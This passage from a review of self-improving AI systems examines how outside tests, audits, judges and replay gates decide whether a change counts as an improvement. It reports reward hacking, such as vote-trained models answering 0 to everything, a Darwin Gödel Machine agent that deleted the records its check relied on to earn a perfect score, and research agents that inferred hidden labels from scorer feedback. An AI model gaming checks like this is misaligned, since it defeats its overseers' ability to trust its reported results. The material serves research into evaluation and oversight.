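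### How much of the gain came from rollback

The sealed audit both brings in outside evidence and lets the system keep a good program when the next one is worse. Guo and colleagues separated these two changes in a smaller trial with four models, giving every arrangement the same number of proposals.

| Breakout, average of four models | Final score | Loss from best to final program | Rejections per run |
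|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Own tests with rollback | 13.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Sealed audit | 15.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

Rollback based on the agents' own tests achieved about four-fifths of the sealed audit's gain. Agents in all three arrangements found programs of similar quality, with average peaks of 14.6, 14.4 and 15.8, but the unprotected agents then lost nearly half of what they had found. So in this trial, much of the benefit came from not overwriting a good program, and the agents' own tests were good enough to prevent most of that loss.

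In the larger experiment, the same four models achieved only about a quarter of the sealed audit's gain when they used their own tests with rollback, compared with four-fifths in the smaller trial. The smaller trial is the fairer comparison because the researchers didn't equalise the number of proposals in the larger one, but the difference shows how uncertain the share is. GPT-5.5 with its own tests and rollback averaged 7.2 in one experiment and 19.9 in the other.

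The sealed audit also beat the unprotected loop in 9 of 12 comparisons on three other games and tied in two. One of the nine wins is doubtful because GPT-5.5 averaged 801 on Ms. Pac-Man with the audit, while the paper lists its unprotected average as 779 in one table and 879 in another.

### When the audit is wrong

The audit uses a limited number of games, so it can also choose the worse program. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gate accepted a candidate that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but performance in the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The gate then rejected the next 19 candidates, whose audit scores were all between 5.7 and 8.0.

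Those rejections protected the system from much worse programs but left it with the weaker of its two good ones. If the gate keeps only the current program, the system can't return to an earlier version, even if someone later discovers the mistake. Keeping every accepted program and occasionally comparing them on new games would let the system go back, but would require more testing.

The audit's tolerance for small declines could also cause drift. Suppose it accepts any candidate within 5% of the incumbent's score. Because each comparison uses the latest incumbent, ten successive declines of 5% would all pass and leave the program with about 60% of its original score. A stricter rule would prevent this but would reject more good candidates that happened to do slightly worse on the audit games.

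### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In reinforcement learning, training makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. When researchers train a model on maths this way, they usually reward answers that match an answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the key with the model's own majority vote:

1. Give the model 16 problems and collect 32 answers to each.
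2. For each problem, take the most common answer as correct.
3. Reward every answer that matches it, update the weights, and repeat with new problems.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At best, the training roughly doubled the model's accuracy. With two of the training sets, the model's peak accuracy matched its peak from training with the real answers.

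On DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on real answers kept improving. Shafayat and colleagues read the failed model's outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The reward jumped just as accuracy began to fall, so a gate that relied on the reward would have accepted the change as a large improvement.

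This outcome is unsurprising given the scoring rule. If all 32 answers to a problem match, each earns the full reward, so a model that gives the same answer to every problem always earns it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model after 846 steps of training on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because every attempt at each question gave 0.

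Even without such a shortcut, voting reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often, right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves this for a single problem.

One of the three remedies Shafayat and colleagues tried was to set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their real answers, and stop training when accuracy on these peaked. This preserved nearly all of the gain on the other tests, so a small amount of outside evidence was enough to detect the collapse, though far too little to train on.

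They also tried using the original model's majority answers, collected before any training, as fixed labels. Answering 0 to everything then earns little reward, because the labels differ from problem to problem and no longer change with the model. Training was stable and worked about as well as taking a new vote at each step, but the fixed labels still contain all the original model's mistakes.

The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The researchers could identify these without an answer key by how strongly the original model's answers agreed. The model went through these problems three times without collapsing and did about as well as one trained on the whole set with real answers. Easy problems presumably help because the vote is usually right, so solving them remains the easier way to earn the reward.

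*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same sharp decline under majority voting in three other Qwen models. A variant that also used rephrased versions of each question stayed stable. A model that answered 0 to everything would still give matching answers to the original and rephrased questions, so rephrasing may make the shortcut harder to find without removing it.

### Why wrong labels can still help

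The best evidence for self-generated labels comes from Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They point out that each training step adds up the changes computed from a batch of problems and applies the total to the model's weights. A wrong label on one problem therefore matters only if wrong labels on other problems push the weights in a similar direction.

Suppose each of 256 problems pushes the weights by one unit. The pushes add up to 256 units if they all share a direction, but typically to only about 16, the square root of 256, if their directions are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues found that correct labels produce pushes in partly shared directions, because good reasoning on one problem resembles good reasoning on another, whereas the errors of the majority vote were about as unrelated as random noise.

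They measured this in five models by comparing the change majority labels would cause with the change real answers would cause. On their scale, 1 means the two changes have the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. After correction for sampling noise, all five models scored 1, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined change should still have made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

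The researchers then deliberately reversed some of the labels. When they reversed about 20% at random, the measure stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share in a consistent pattern, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, it fell to 0.29. With 31% reversed in this pattern, it fell to −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from correct answers.

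These measurements explain why self-generated labels can work at first, but the training runs also show a limit. After 20 steps, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy on 500 held-out problems had risen by 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 points with real answers. When answers were chosen by majority vote over 64 attempts, accuracy rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels, compared with 84.5% with real answers. Training on its own votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

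The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest held-out problems. Training on votes corrected 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation would explain. Wilson and colleagues also cite an earlier method, TTRL, that raised another Qwen model's majority-vote accuracy on the same 500 problems from 66.4% to 85.2% without an answer key. Training on a wrong majority answer can't correct that answer, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

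Twenty steps are too few to test whether collapse would follow later. Between the third and eleventh steps, the errors from different steps were already slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than random noise would. Earlier research that Wilson and colleagues cite found that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the early gains in these experiments may have little to do with the quality of the votes.

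The two groups also disagree about fixed labels. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced far less useful change. Shafayat and colleagues found little difference in final performance between fixed and current labels. Fixing the labels prevents the model from influencing them, but it may slow learning.

### Code models that select their own training data

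A model can also judge its own work by deciding which of its outputs to train on. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested this with four small code models. In each of five rounds, a model generated programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained to imitate those. In some runs the filter was an outside rule. It accepted programs that compiled, meaning Python could read them without a syntax error, or programs that were long enough and not too repetitive.

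In other runs, the model itself selected the best quarter of its programs, either by choosing those it found most predictable or by ranking them by how much more likely it was to label them "good" than "bad". The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a test of programming ability, with the better of the two filters of each kind.

| Model | Before training | No filter | Best outside filter | Best self-filter |
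|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse, whichever filter it used. But the self-filters did better than the outside rules for three of the four models, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that stable training requires outside verification. This advantage was not consistent on MBPP+, a second programming test, where StarCoder2 solved 6.6% of problems when it ranked its own programs and 17.2% with no filter.

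The outside rules did so little partly because they check very little. For the Qwen model in the fifth round, 89.8% of the programs that passed the compile check ran successfully, compared with 32.0% of those the model chose itself and 33.4% with no filter. But the compile check mostly separated programs that ran from programs that didn't, and a program that runs can still compute the wrong thing.

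Adding outside data didn't solve the problem either. In one comparison, a model trained on its own unfiltered programs kept 36% of its starting score after five rounds. A model trained with a filter kept 25%, and one trained with a filter plus 5% fresh, verified programs kept 18%. Song and colleagues ran each arrangement only once in their robustness checks, so the order of these results may be partly luck. Still, the results don't support the idea that a small amount of good data is always enough.

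Song and colleagues also prove that a self-filter has no effect if it is equally likely to accept anything the model tends to write. For example, if it accepts half of the correct programs and half of the incorrect ones, the proportion of correct programs stays the same. They argue that self-filters drift towards this state as the model trains on its own style. As evidence, they report that the predictability-based filter accepted 16.7% of SantaCoder's programs in the first round and 23.5% in the fifth. But a higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the filter has become worse at telling good programs from bad ones.

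### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap, and they usually use it to explain how a model can improve by judging its own work.

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems, and its own check accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 20% of the incorrect ones. Of every 100 solutions, the check accepts 36 correct ones and 12 incorrect ones, so 75% of the accepted solutions are correct. Training on the accepted solutions could improve the model considerably.

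Now suppose that most of the incorrect solutions come from a misunderstanding that also affects the check, so the check accepts 70% of them. It still accepts 36 correct solutions but also 42 incorrect ones, so only 46% of the accepted solutions are right. The check recognises correct solutions as well as before, but selection now barely increases the share of solutions that are correct.

Checking factors by multiplying them is much easier than finding them, because the rules of multiplication don't depend on how anyone found the factors. The gap is much smaller between writing a test for a Breakout program and writing the program itself. The test's author has to know how the ball bounces and how the game handles paddle commands, which is much of what the program's author has to know. Checking the program becomes easier than writing it only when the agent can run it in a real game and read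 the score.

Majority voting also has a gap, since the most common of 32 answers is often better than a single answer. Training on the vote closes this gap, because once all 32 answers agree, the vote adds no information to a single answer. In Wilson and colleagues' results, the gap was narrowing, with single-attempt accuracy rising much faster than majority accuracy. Once the gap has closed, voting can't show which further changes are improvements, although it still rewards any change that increases agreement.

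### A second model as judge

Another way to avoid sharing errors is to have a different model do the judging. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two judges wrongly approves 20% of bad changes, and the gate accepts a change only if both approve. With p as each judge's error rate and r as the correlation between their errors,

chance that both are wrong = p² + r·p(1 − p).

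If the judges' errors are independent (r = 0), both judges are wrong on 4% of bad changes. At a correlation of r = 0.5, both are wrong on 12%. If they always make the same mistakes, both are wrong on 20% and the second judge adds nothing.

Adding more judges may not help much. Suppose each judge is wrong about one bad change in five. For half of all bad changes, every judge reaches the same verdict for the same reason, and for the other half they judge independently, so the correlation between any two judges is 0.5. Ten fully independent judges would all be wrong about one bad change in ten million, but ten of these correlated judges would all be wrong about one in ten, and adding more would barely lower that rate.

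Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, because the vote includes weaker models and nobody knows in advance which model is best. But the 87% figure is strong evidence that the models' errors are related.

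*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares many more models and finds the same pattern, especially among models that share features. Two Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing judges from different companies may not prevent this. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on over 99% of their shared errors. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, so a stronger judge could make fewer errors, but its remaining errors could be less independent.

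Earlier work had already found that models make similar mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly. If the models had been guessing, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to each question. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100% across questions.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A badly worded question can lead every model to the same wrong option, and if the answer key is wrong, models that agree on the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake. These studies also test how well models answer questions rather than how well they judge changes. Both tasks rely on the same knowledge, so shared errors probably carry over, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

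The weak evidence of family resemblance from Zenil and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the benefit of using a judge from another family. They report correlations of 0.47 within families and 0.29 across them. Under the formula above, two judges who each miss 20% of bad changes would both miss 11.5% of them if they came from the same family and 8.6% if they came from different families. This is only an illustration, because those correlations don't measure mistakes in judging, but it suggests that a judge from another family is somewhat better, though still far from independent.

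Judges can also have preferences unrelated to quality. Song and colleagues cite research showing that language models give higher scores to text in their own style. This bias would favour candidates from the judge's own model family even if the judge and the proposer understood the task differently.

Wilson and colleagues found that a separate judge can be slightly worse than a model's own majority vote. They tested a reward model, a model trained to score answers, on the responses of a small Qwen model. Training on the reward model's scores would have moved the weights in a direction about 11 degrees away from the one given by real answers, whereas the majority vote showed no measurable deviation. The reward model's errors were also much more alike from problem to problem, because it gave higher scores to certain kinds of response on every problem. This deviation is small in a single step,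 but a consistent bias can add up over many steps.

The evidence a judge can examine may therefore matter more than who made the judge. If a judge from the same model family as the proposer runs a Breakout program in the real game, it could catch a mistake that ten models from ten companies all miss when they only read the code.

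## Self-improving systems scored by outside tests

Several teams have built systems in which an AI proposes changes and a benchmark, a competition or a scoring program written by people judges them. Some have raised their scores a great deal, in a few cases to about the level of good human work. The significance of these gains depends on what the test measures and on how much the system can learn about the test or alter the evidence the test relies on.

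### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test scores instead of proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. The agent can rewrite all the code around the language model, but the model's weights stay fixed. Each round goes as follows:

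1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming problems, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

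The gate therefore admits almost any working candidate, and the score mainly affects how often an agent produces successors. This allows temporary declines, such as the two drops in score in the line that led to the best agent. A comparison version without an archive, which always built on its latest working agent, did worse because one poor change made all later changes harder.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real Python projects. The original agent solved 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving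 agents.

In the Polyglot run, picking the best of 80 agents on a small test probably inflated the score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 problems used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the small test overstated the gain by nearly half.

Tests on a different benchmark are better evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score, so most of its improvement can't have come from fitting particular problems. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5% compared with the original's 20.0%. The new code also helped when the agent ran on other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score on 200 SWE-bench problems rose from 19.0% to 59.5%.

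Neither benchmark directly measures how well an agent improves itself. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that are better at programming are also better at self-improvement, since rewriting an agent is a programming task. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, relies less on that assumption. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search with a measure of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another successor, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

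### A perfect score without a repair

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in how the language model used its tools. With very long inputs, the model sometimes made up a tool's output without running the tool. In one case it wrote that a set of tests had passed when it had run none. Each agent attempted three programming problems, and a hidden program checked the records for invented tool use and gave a score of up to 2.

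Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes without fixing anything. It had stopped recording the information the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave that part alone. Selecting the highest score would have favored this agent over the partly repaired one.

The agent could neither read nor edit the checking program, but it could rewrite the code that produced the records, so it still controlled part of the validation. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of gaming was more common when agents could see the checking program, so hiding the program helped but wasn't enough. A program outside the agent could have recorded the tool use instead, leaving the agent no record to alter.

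### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs instead of the agent that writes them. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as an evolutionary search in which a language model edits a program and an automatic scorer measures whether the new version behaves better. AlphaEvolve has produced mathematical procedures, scheduling methods and low-level code for hardware.

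Matrix multiplication shows how strong such a scorer can be. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. A scorer can check a method like his by expanding its formulas, comparing each entry of the result with the definition of matrix multiplication, and counting the multiplications used. One of AlphaEvolve's results was a faster matrix-multiplication algorithm.

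Other problems are harder to score. Suppose a scorer uses last month's computing jobs to test a program that schedules them. The highest-scoring program might do badly next month if people start running a different kind of job, or it might be too convoluted for engineers to maintain. A scorer can account for these risks only if somebody thinks of them and finds a way to measure them.

Chen and colleagues list AlphaEvolve among the systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development infrastructure. This makes it indirectly self-improving, because faster code can speed up the training of the models that propose later programs. But faster training doesn't by itself make the next model better at proposing programs. People would still have to use the savings on something that does, and use a different test to find out whether it worked.

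### Training a larger model in a competition

Testing a program may take seconds, but testing a way to train a large model can take days or weeks. Shi and colleagues at Amazon built a system that searches for better ways to post-train a model, which means training it further after its initial general training. The model had 30 billion weights and was entered in an NVIDIA challenge made up of logic puzzles.

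In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same workspace, which people had checked beforehand. One agent repeated the standard training to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as changing the data or the training schedule. A managing agent read the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round, including the recommended settings. These instructions are the part of itself that the system modifies. The original workspace never changed, so the agents always compared their results with the same starting point.

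The researchers first tried specialised agents that built on one another's unfinished work, as a human team might. They think this failed because accidental changes accumulated along with the intended ones and made it hard to tell what had caused a gain.

The system tracked an internal score, which it could calculate itself, and the score on the competition's public leaderboard.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
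|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents found ways to do much better on equation puzzles, which had looked like the model's main weakness. The internal score rose nine points, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When the agents gave these puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The managing agent then told the others to accept lower internal scores if the leaderboard score improved. The system's final leaderboard score of 0.86 placed it 8th of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, just behind the best human entry at 0.87.

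Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence, but that probably gives the agents too much credit. The managing agent's fixed rules, which it couldn't edit, already required it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The agents found out where the internal score was misleading, but people had decided in advance which score should take precedence. With only the internal score, the system would have counted the third round as its greatest success.

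The leaderboard score is also imperfect evidence, because the system consulted it in every round. With only a few dozen candidates, the system can't have overfitted to the score by much, but a final gain of one point could still be partly luck. The result also comes from a single campaign with one model and one competition. The same system finished training models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but there was no human result to compare them with, so Shi and colleagues claim only that the process runs at that size.

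### Agents that research weak supervision

Anthropic has used an outside score to judge research on AI safety. The problem was how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker model that makes many mistakes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues treat this as a small version of the problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Their weak model had half a billion weights and their strong one four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

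The score was the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model trained by the new method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

For example, suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75% without them has recovered 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 cumulative hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the agents worked more hours than two people could in seven days, and they could invent new methods while the researchers were adapting known ones. It does show that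 agents can make rapid progress on a research problem when a program can score each attempt.

People still shaped the search by giving each agent a different general direction to explore, such as filtering the data or studying the model's internal signals. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, made slower progress and ended with a lower score.

#### Attempts to game the score

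The correct labels were outside the agents' workspace, and a remote program returned only a score. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they gradually came to use the hidden test as part of development. Some retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Some used small changes in the score to work out hidden labels for the examples they were least sure about. Others found patterns in the data that revealed the right label or, on a coding task, ran the programs to see whether they worked. These shortcuts avoided the problem of learning from a weak supervisor.

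None of the researchers had predicted these tactics, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tactics.

Wen and colleagues also included harder test questions from different sources to catch methods that fitted the training data too closely. In maths and coding, some of the shortcuts still worked because these questions contained the same giveaway patterns. Testing on unfamiliar questions is therefore not enough if those questions share whatever makes the shortcut possible.

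#### Whether the methods transferred

The researchers then applied two of the methods from the chat task to maths and coding, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods themselves. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the best method, which scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human result. The other method worked on maths but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

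Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they drew out the larger model's judgments poorly, and they had tried only one simple way to do it. So far, the agents' methods sometimes carry over to new data but haven't improved a production model.

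Claude itself didn't change during this experiment, so it tests whether agents can do some of the work of AI development, not whether an agent can improve itself. It also doesn't settle how much structure such agents need. Wen and colleagues found that a prescribed sequence of research steps made their agents perform worse. But in *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that written workflows and rules based on human experience helped agents post-train small models, raising one agent's score from 12.13 to 19.58. The tasks and models differ, so both findings could be right.

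### Constraints alongside the score

A change that makes a system less safe usually won't lower its task score unless it also makes the system worse at the task. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) includes, as one example of feedback for agents that operate a computer, a model that looks at the final screen. Such a model would give full marks to an agent that sent the user's card number to a stranger before booking the right flight, because the confirmation page would look the same.

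An obvious response is to check certain rules as well as the score. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried this with a model of 8 billion weights on 189 tasks, divided equally among coding, maths and truthful question answering. The weights stayed fixed, and the model revised its answers for up to 20 cycles in response to prompts about their faults. The system monitored three things:

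- whether each answer obeyed stated rules, such as using valid code or not inventing facts
- how far the answers had moved from the model's original ones in meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern
- how likely the model was to lose its earlier gains

It was supposed to stop if an answer broke every rule, or if either of the other measures passed a threshold.

| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Rule violations |
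|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0 |
| Maths | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 170 |

Rules about code are easy to check mechanically, and the model never broke them. Truthfulness improved least. Every violation was a failure of truthfulness, and over half were invented facts. After a single violation, the process continued and the system mentioned the violation in the next prompt.

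The experiment can't show that the safeguards helped, because Sahoo and colleagues never ran the same process without them. The gains also don't show how the model would do on new tasks, because the system compared each answer with a reference solution and used the result to write the next prompt. Some of the reported figures conflict. The paper gives the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and it counts 3,780 cycles, which is exactly 20 for every task and would mean that none stopped early.

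The measure of movement counts correcting a false answer as drift, because the correction changes the answer's meaning, but it doesn't count repeating the original falsehood. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors may miss a problem that was there from the start.

### Replaying earlier cases

Replaying earlier cases can also catch damage to things the system already did well. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents write new rules for themselves after a failure, while the language model stays fixed. A separate program decides which rules to keep, and the agent can't edit that program, its scoring or its stored cases.

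To test a rule, the program replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two in which something went well. The rule has to improve the relevant measure by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, and it must not lower any measure by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

Across 16 runs with four language models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the program kept 1,244. It rejected 383 rules because of their replay results, and 211 of those had helped with the original failure but damaged something else. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211, and they would have been about a third of the rules it accepted on replay.

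The number of harmful rules could be higher or lower than 211. If a rule breaks one in ten of the things an agent used to do well, two randomly chosen sessions will reveal the damage only 19% of the time. But a score can also fall by chance, because agents don't behave identically each time. Four measures on five sessions make 20 comparisons, and if each had a 3% chance of a false alarm, the program would reject almost half of all harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues didn't repeat the replays to measure how often the verdict changes.

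When replay isn't possible, the program monitors the next three sessions instead, which is a much weaker test. The test doesn't check for damage elsewhere, and if the program has no record of how often the failure occurred before, it assumes the failure occurred every time. Suppose the failure occurs in 30% of sessions and the new rule does nothing. The program will keep the rule unless the failure happens in all three sessions, so it keeps a useless rule about 97% of the time. Replay was unavailable for one benchmark, Terminal-Bench, and the program rejected no rules in the four runs on that benchmark.

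Agents with the self-healing system had a higher average task score than ordinary agents in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was clearly larger than chance in only two. The larger of those two gains was from 0.701 to 0.723. The system also cost 1.72 times as much to run and sometimes gave the agent extra turns, which may explain some of the benefit. The system was not compared with agents that kept every rule they wrote, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

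Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. In one run, the system's advantage over the ordinary agent fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too many for the agent to use well. Another check replayed stored cases with all the rules active, but it tested for a sizeable drop on a single case and missed a small decline spread over many tasks.

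### What people supplied

In all these systems, people fixed the terms on which a change counts as an improvement.

| System | What changes | What judges the change | What stays fixed | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Programming benchmarks | The language model and the search procedure | The benchmarks, safeguards and monitoring |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for chosen problems | Automatic scorers | The scorer for each problem | The problems and scorers |
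| A-Evolve-Training | Training methods and search instructions | A competition leaderboard | The starting workspace and the manager's rules | The workspace, the rules and the choice of leaderboard |
| Anthropic's research agents | Methods for training another model | A remote scorer with hidden labels | Claude's weights | The problem, data, starting directions and checks for gaming |
| SAHOO | Answers and improvement prompts | Reference answers and rule checks | The model's weights | The tasks, rules and calibration labels |
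| Self-healing harness | The agent's rules | Replayed or later sessions | The language model and the gate | The measures, thresholds and benchmarks |

Chen and colleagues call this kind of work bounded self-refinement, because the system improves against a fixed outside evaluator. In open-ended self-improvement, by contrast, the system also changes the criteria or the process of improvement. They place nearly all the papers they survey in the first category.

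Within those limits, the evidence for improvement is good. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on a second benchmark and the transfer of Anthropic's best method to maths are hard to explain as luck or as fitting one test. It is less clear how much of a gain comes from self-modification rather than extra computing. Jiang argues that answering this requires a comparison with a system that has the same budget but doesn't modify itself, and says that such measurements are still missing for the agents in that survey.

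People also had to recognise when a high score was false. The scoring programs gave a perfect score to the agent that hadn't made its repair, and high scores to the research agents that had worked out hidden labels. The researchers found these cases by examining how the agents had earned their scores, which takes far more time than reading the scores and becomes harder as the number of changes grows.

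## Cases in which an outside test was wrong or came under attack

Outside tests can be faulty, so a system can pass one for the wrong reasons even if it has no influence over the test. This has happened with a chemistry laboratory, a proof checker, two programming benchmarks and a hacking evaluation. Not all of the systems tested were modifying themselves, but a self-modifying system could use any of these tests to decide whether to accept a change.

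### A laboratory that interpreted its own measurements

The instruments in a robotic laboratory supply outside evidence, but somebody or something has to interpret what they record. In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with Google DeepMind, reported that an automated laboratory called the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe the process:

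1. People chose target compounds from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. The calculations predicted that these compounds would be stable or nearly so, and the main database of known inorganic crystals didn't list them.
2. Machine learning models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target.
3. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product by X-ray diffraction.
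4. A neural network identified the compounds in the product, and a second program adjusted a model of their structure until its calculated pattern fitted the measured one.
5. If no more than half of the product was the target, another program proposed new recipes.

A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, and the resulting peaks depend on how its atoms are arranged. Software identifies a compound by comparing these peaks with a reference pattern. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so the researchers simulated them from structures in the Materials Project database. The same database therefore supplied both the list of compounds to make and the structures used to identify them.

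That database contains only ordered structures, in which each kind of atom has its own positions. In many real compounds, two kinds of atom share the same positions at random. Chemists call this compositional disorder, and it is hard to represent in the calculations. An ordered version of a known disordered compound could appear in the database as an unknown material. The two versions can have almost the same X-ray pattern, so the A-Lab could make the known compound and record it as the new material.

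Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that this had happened repeatedly. They examined 43 compounds, including two that people had helped to make. They found at least one of the following problems in 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
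|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one too poorly to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

"Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" accepted that the A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted, but other groups had published all three between 2021 and 2023. The paper concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

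One of the disputed compounds was Mg₃NiO₄, made of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. If the two metals were ordered as predicted, the pattern would have an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees, and the measured pattern has none. It looks like a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide, and mixtures fall roughly on a line between them. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.20311, so the share of nickel among its metal atoms is about

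(4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 26%.

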